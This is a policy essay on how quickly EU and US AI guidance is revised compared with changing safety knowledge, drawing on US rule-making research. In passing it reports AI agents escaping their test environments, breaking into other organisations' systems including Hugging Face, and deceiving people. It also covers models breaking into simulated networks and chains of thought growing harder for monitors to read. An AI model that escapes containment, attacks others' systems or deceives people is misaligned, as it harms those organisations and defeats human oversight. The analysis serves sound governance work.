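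## Whether AI guidance is revised as fast as safety knowledge changes

The EU has so far changed its AI legislation before its AI guidance, even though one of the main arguments for guidance is that officials can change it faster. Lawmakers amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026, two years after passing it, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval that June. As far as is known, the code of practice and the Commission's guidelines, both from July 2025, were still unchanged in early December 2026.

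Parts of the EU code may already be out of date, because it was finished a year before AI agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In most fields, a document less than 17 months old would count as new. US bank supervisors, for example, kept the core of their guidance on models for fifteen years.

### How long US agencies take to make rules

Research on ossification first examined binding US regulations. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that rule-making had acquired so many extra steps that agencies were looking for less open ways to make policy. By the 1990s, an agency often had to take comments on a rule, analyse its economic effects, and answer every serious objection in detail in case a judge sent the whole rule back.

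In *Justice Denied*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, McGarity (2013) argued that an agency that has gone through the expense of writing a rule has "every incentive to leave well enough alone" rather than revise it. McGarity added that the agency also has less reason to experiment, because undoing a failed experiment would cost as much as starting it.

Two studies by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested whether rule-making was as slow as this suggests. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that they could issue many rules fairly quickly. These data begin after ossification had supposedly set in, so *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) used 2,718 rules that the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990 to compare the years before and after 1976.

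The department issued over 50 percent more rules a year in the later period and still finished about 88 percent of those it proposed, but it took longer. Before 1976 it finished about 80 percent of its rules within 200 days of proposing them, and afterwards only about 40 percent. Still, it finished about 90 percent of the later rules within two years, and fewer than 1 percent of all the rules took five years. Some of the extra time may have been useful, since the average National Park Service proposal grew from 1,161 words to 3,206, which gave the public more to comment on. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) lists earlier studies that also cast doubt on ossification, including one of 150 EPA rules that found almost no link between White House review and delay.

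Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Yackees had started measuring rule-making time too late. A study of 90 EPA rules found that the agency spent an average of four years preparing a proposal and only a year and a half finishing it. Pierce also objected that most of the Interior Department's rules were uncontroversial, whereas ossification affects the rules with the highest stakes. Agencies issue only about a hundred economically significant rules a year. He added that courts had already slowed rule-making before 1976, which makes the comparison between the two periods less useful.

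The first two objections are strong. But Pierce goes too far in using the EPA figures to suggest that most Interior Department rules really took six to eight years, because air pollution standards probably need more preparation than routine public land rules. Pierce also admits that nobody had systematically studied a large sample of high-stakes rules. McGarity has since conceded that the process works reasonably well for minor rules and even for many major ones. The two sides therefore disagree less than their articles' titles suggest. Agencies issue ordinary rules quickly and can take many years over the few that companies fight hardest.

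The Yackees' own data support the same conclusion. The Fish and Wildlife Service finished fewer than 60 percent of its endangered species rules within a year, compared with nearly all its other rules. The endangered species rules may have taken longer because they were politically charged or depended on complex scientific evidence, both of which are also true of rules for frontier AI.

These studies explain why officials turn to guidance, but none measured how long agencies take to revise it, so they don't show whether officials keep it up to date. The Yackees tried to count the policy documents that the Interior Department issued without public comment, but no single source lists them all.

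### Why an old text survives

An agency can usually change guidance without most of the steps McGarity describes, so procedure can't be the main reason it leaves old guidance unrevised. The EU code is partly an exception, because drafting it took about a year of workshops and consultation, and few officials would want to repeat that often.

The AI Office also can't change what signatories have promised without their agreement. In its general FAQ on the code, the European Commission says it will share any updated text with signatories and invite them to sign it, so each company could decide again whether to take part. Online platforms dropped almost a third of their promises when the EU reopened its disinformation code, so an official who wants to tighten one measure in the AI code has to consider whether some companies would leave.

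Companies are building on the code's current text. OpenAI's governance framework covers the same four risks as the code. If that list changed, a compliance team that had organised its tests and reports around it would have to redo some of the work. The AI Office's staff are learning to check reports against the current measures. In the United States, California may accept federal guidance on incident reporting in place of its own rules, but only if the federal standards are about as strict. If a federal agency relaxed guidance that California had accepted, developers could lose the option of following it instead of the state's rules.

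Revising guidance can embarrass the officials who do it. Suppose the AI Office proposed stricter isolation for AI agents during tests. The Commission would have to explain why it had found the code adequate in 2025. A company that had followed the old measure might see the new one as an extra demand, and someone suing it could cite the change as evidence that its earlier precautions were too weak. Officials can avoid these problems by leaving the text unchanged and asking for better isolation in private.

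### How often AI guidance has changed

The table shows how long each document went before its first revision or, if there has been none, its age in early December 2026.

| Document | Issued | Who can change it | Review clause | First revision | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | AI Office proposes, each signatory decides | AI Office encourages review "as appropriate" and has promised one at least every two years | None known | 16 so far |
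| Commission guidelines | July 2025 | Commission | When experience, technology or a court ruling makes it necessary | None known | 16 so far |
| US framework for pre-release review | August 2026 | Executive branch | Unpublished | Unknown | 4 so far |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | State legislature | State agency recommends updates to key definitions every year, starting by January 2027 | None known | 14 so far |
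| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Anthropic | Set by the company | October 2024 | 13 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | OpenAI | Set by the company | April 2025 | 16 |

The "as appropriate" in the first row comes from Article 56(8) of the AI Act, which sets no deadline. The two-year promise is in the Commission's FAQ, not in the code. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included an appendix with recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing the code, but the final safety chapter has no such appendix. The drafters instead asked the Commission, in a statement published with the chapter, to present a way of updating the chapter at the same time as the code.

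By this measure the EU code is not unusually slow. OpenAI could have changed its framework at any time and took 16 months. The AI Office has not missed a deadline either, since the first review of the code is not due until July 2027. Anthropic, by contrast, has changed its policy at least three more times since 2024, but in the February 2026 version it dropped its promise to halt training, so frequent revision can also make the rules weaker.

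### Events since July 2025

Some of the code's measures specify a number or method, while others ask companies to do whatever is appropriate, and events have tested both kinds.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into its small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The conditions favoured the models, since their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into that network.

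Under the code, companies promise to protect their models from theft by outside criminals, among others. The glossary, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines such attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This definition is probably out of date. It made sense when people did most of the work in an attack, but if criminals get hold of a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, a smaller group with less money could do as much damage, and ten professionals could do far more.

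The surrounding text is more general, which partly makes up for this. When a company decides whom to defend against, it must also consider "other expected threat actors" and the current and expected capabilities of its models. A careful security team would therefore prepare for attackers who use AI, but a company that wanted to spend less could still cite the ten professionals to justify weaker security.

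The agents that left their test environments in July 2026 exposed a narrower gap. The code calls for companies to keep models in sandboxes, which are isolated from other systems, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company. But an agent can do serious damage without copying itself out, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The code's broader terms do cover such an episode, because every signatory must assess loss of control as one of four risks and must report a serious cyberattack involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role.

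The sandbox measure also doesn't apply to every model, because it is part of the code's security commitment, which companies need not follow for a model less capable than one anyone can download. As downloadable models improve, this exemption covers more models without anyone revising the code. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little by stealing such a model, but the model may still be able to attack someone else's computers.

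General wording has worked best for models that are becoming harder to monitor, a problem the Commission raised with OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. Under the code, a company must tell the AI Office about anything that materially changes the risks. One of the examples is a chain of thought that has become "less legible by humans", so officials would not need a new text to ask about it. But the code refers only to "emerging" safeguards and does not specify how to monitor such a model, because nobody has a reliable method yet.

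The code can also spread lessons between companies. A signatory must reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that one of its models is too dangerous. The incident can involve another company's model if the two are similar. Google, for example, may have had to check its own test environments after OpenAI's agents escaped from theirs. If companies took this duty seriously, they could respond to new evidence within weeks. They send their frameworks to the AI Office and publish at most a summary, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any company has taken the duty seriously.

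### Gaps in the rules on biological risk

The drawback of general wording is easiest to see with biological weapons. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the research institute GovAI, identifies three problems. Companies test and report biological risks in such different ways that officials can't easily compare the results. Companies mostly assess ordinary public releases and are less consistent in assessing other forms of access. And officials can see little of how companies monitor and respond to warning signs.

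The code lets a company express a risk as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another "adequate" format. Companies can therefore adopt better methods as they appear, but one may rate a risk "moderate" that another would rate "high". GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

The second problem has become more important since the code came out. In a trusted access programme, a company gives selected users a model with fewer safeguards. The code's examples of safety measures include limiting access to vetted users. In GovAI's view, trusted access may change a model's biological risk and so needs its own assessment. Both views are reasonable, because vetting keeps most criminals out, but the people who pass get a more dangerous tool.

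Companies could follow many of GovAI's nine recommendations now, but others depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or a revised code. Under the present code, one company can report its results in GovAI's format while its competitors use their own, which would not help officials compare results across companies.

Revising the code quickly would not always help, because safety research takes time too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks, even though such models do well on written biology tests. By the time the results came out, newer models had replaced those in the trial, so if officials had relaxed the code because of it, they would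 have based the change on models that companies no longer considered their best. The trial also shows that written tests can overstate how much a model helps in practice, and this lesson stays useful for longer than the results for particular models. The code already lists studies of human users among the methods companies can choose.

### New readings of the same text

The AI Office has adapted the code mostly by telling companies how to interpret it. It does this partly through the signatories' task force, which it announced in February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2026). The task force held its fourth meeting on 17 July.

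At that meeting, companies discussed clauses that let a developer go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released a possibly unsafe one. OpenAI had given itself a similar option in April 2025. The AI Office told companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The code's safety chapter does not mention these clauses, so a company outside the task force would not learn the AI Office's view from the chapter.

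Another example is the European Commission's October study of how to assign responsibility for risk. The study concentrates on the measure the Commission thinks most needs clarification and sets priorities for companies implementing it. A study like this takes less time than a new code and does not need anyone's signature. But it can only develop what is already in the text, so it would be hard to use one to change "ten experienced professionals" to fifty.

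The AI Office follows new developments in AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the office gave an advisory forum an overview of new capabilities, incidents and the use of AI to do AI research, and that the board of member states heard a similar overview two days later. It also describes the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, speaking publicly about agents that had escaped their environments and deceived people. The code's drafters had worried that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for tracking such changes. Officials now seem well informed, but the Commission has not announced how or when it will use this knowledge to revise the code.

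### Ways to keep guidance up to date

Prović describes the basic difficulty. Specific rules can be obsolete before anyone applies them, while vague ones leave companies unsure what to do.

The code deals with changing safety knowledge mainly through a "state of the art" standard, which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what companies already accept as best practice. This standard rises whenever someone invents a better test. It also gives a handful of developers a lot of influence, because they do much of the research that determines the forefront. An official who thinks a company has fallen behind has to prove what the forefront was on a particular date. The code makes this easier by having companies record why they chose a method, and the AI Office can ask to see those records.

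Duties about process also age slowly. A promise to review a safety framework every year makes as much sense in 2030 as in 2025, whereas a fixed threshold may not. But a company can keep that promise by holding the review and deciding that nothing needs to change. Numerical standards are easier to check. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests of a model, and the test dates show whether a company took that long. Even that number may need revising if automated tests become much faster or models become harder to test.

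For security, the code often pairs a lasting objective with a method that companies may replace. One objective is to prevent unauthorised access to stored model parameters, and the suggested methods include encryption "with at least 256-bit security". The code doesn't name an algorithm, so a company can replace a broken one and still keep its promise. A company can also use a different method if it achieves the same objective, but the AI Office then has to judge whether the alternative is as good. Because it has few technical staff, the AI Office may find it easier to expect the listed method, as American officials often do with their own guidance.

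Fixed review dates force an agency to look at its text even when no one is complaining, and they help companies predict when changes will come. They work less well if no one can enforce them. McGarity points out that the law requires the EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years, but the agency has rarely finished on time unless someone sued. The AI Office's two-year promise is only a statement on a web page. Two years is also long for this field. In the Security Institute's tests, less than eight months passed between the first win on its small network and repeated wins on its hardest one.

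The safety chapter suggested combining regular reviews with emergency updates that would take effect immediately, in very rare cases. The escapes of July 2026 would have been a plausible case for one. But under the Commission's current approach, signatories consider a new text before deciding whether to sign it. For an emergency update to work, companies would have to agree in advance to follow it, at least for a short time, and some would probably refuse to sign anything so open-ended.

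Guidance can also be set to expire on a fixed date unless the agency renews it. Officials then have to show that the text is still right. If they ran out of time, signatories would suddenly have to prove compliance in some other way, and a company that disliked the code could end it by delaying its renewal. Merely calling a document temporary does little. McGarity describes "interim final" rules, which US agencies issue without public comment and promise to finalise later. Many have become permanent because the agency never finalised them.

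The most useful change to the EU code would probably be to move its numbers and named methods into a technical annex that a small group of experts could update about every six months. The definition of an attacker and the sandbox measure are already in the glossary and an appendix, but companies signed these along with the rest of the code, so changing them takes as much agreement as changing a main commitment. Signatories could accept in advance that a separate annex would change within limits. The risk is that the most important decisions would also move to the annex, where outsiders would have less chance to object. For example, raising the number of attackers a company must defend itself against from ten to a hundred may cost it more than anything in the main text.

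### The risks of easy revision

Officials can weaken guidance as quickly as they can tighten it. Under pressure from companies or Washington, the AI Office could lower a number in an annex far more quietly than lawmakers could amend the Act. McGarity similarly argues that US agencies become less accountable when they use guidance to avoid rule-making, because the public often has no chance to comment. Reliance on guidance also hurts companies, because relatively junior officials can issue many guidance documents, and a company can't safely base a large investment on a text that may not last.

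Frequent changes to guidance also make unequal treatment harder to detect. If the AI Office accepts a test from one developer in March and rejects the same test from another in September, it may have learned something in between, or it may trust the first company more. Outsiders could tell which only if they knew what had changed and why.

The code sensibly requires companies to number, date and explain each new version of their frameworks, but the rule applies only to companies. The AI Office could do the same, publicly, for its frequently asked questions and the advice it gives the task force. Companies outside the task force would then learn of a new interpretation at the same time as its members. The AI Office would find it harder to change its position quietly, and officials might give less advice if they had to publish all of it.

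A published record would also show whether the guidance was getting stricter or weaker. If the AI Office kept adopting stricter tests as models improved, companies could complain about the cost but would know what to prepare for. If it kept dropping the measures that companies found hardest, campaigners and member states could object while there was still time to reverse the change.
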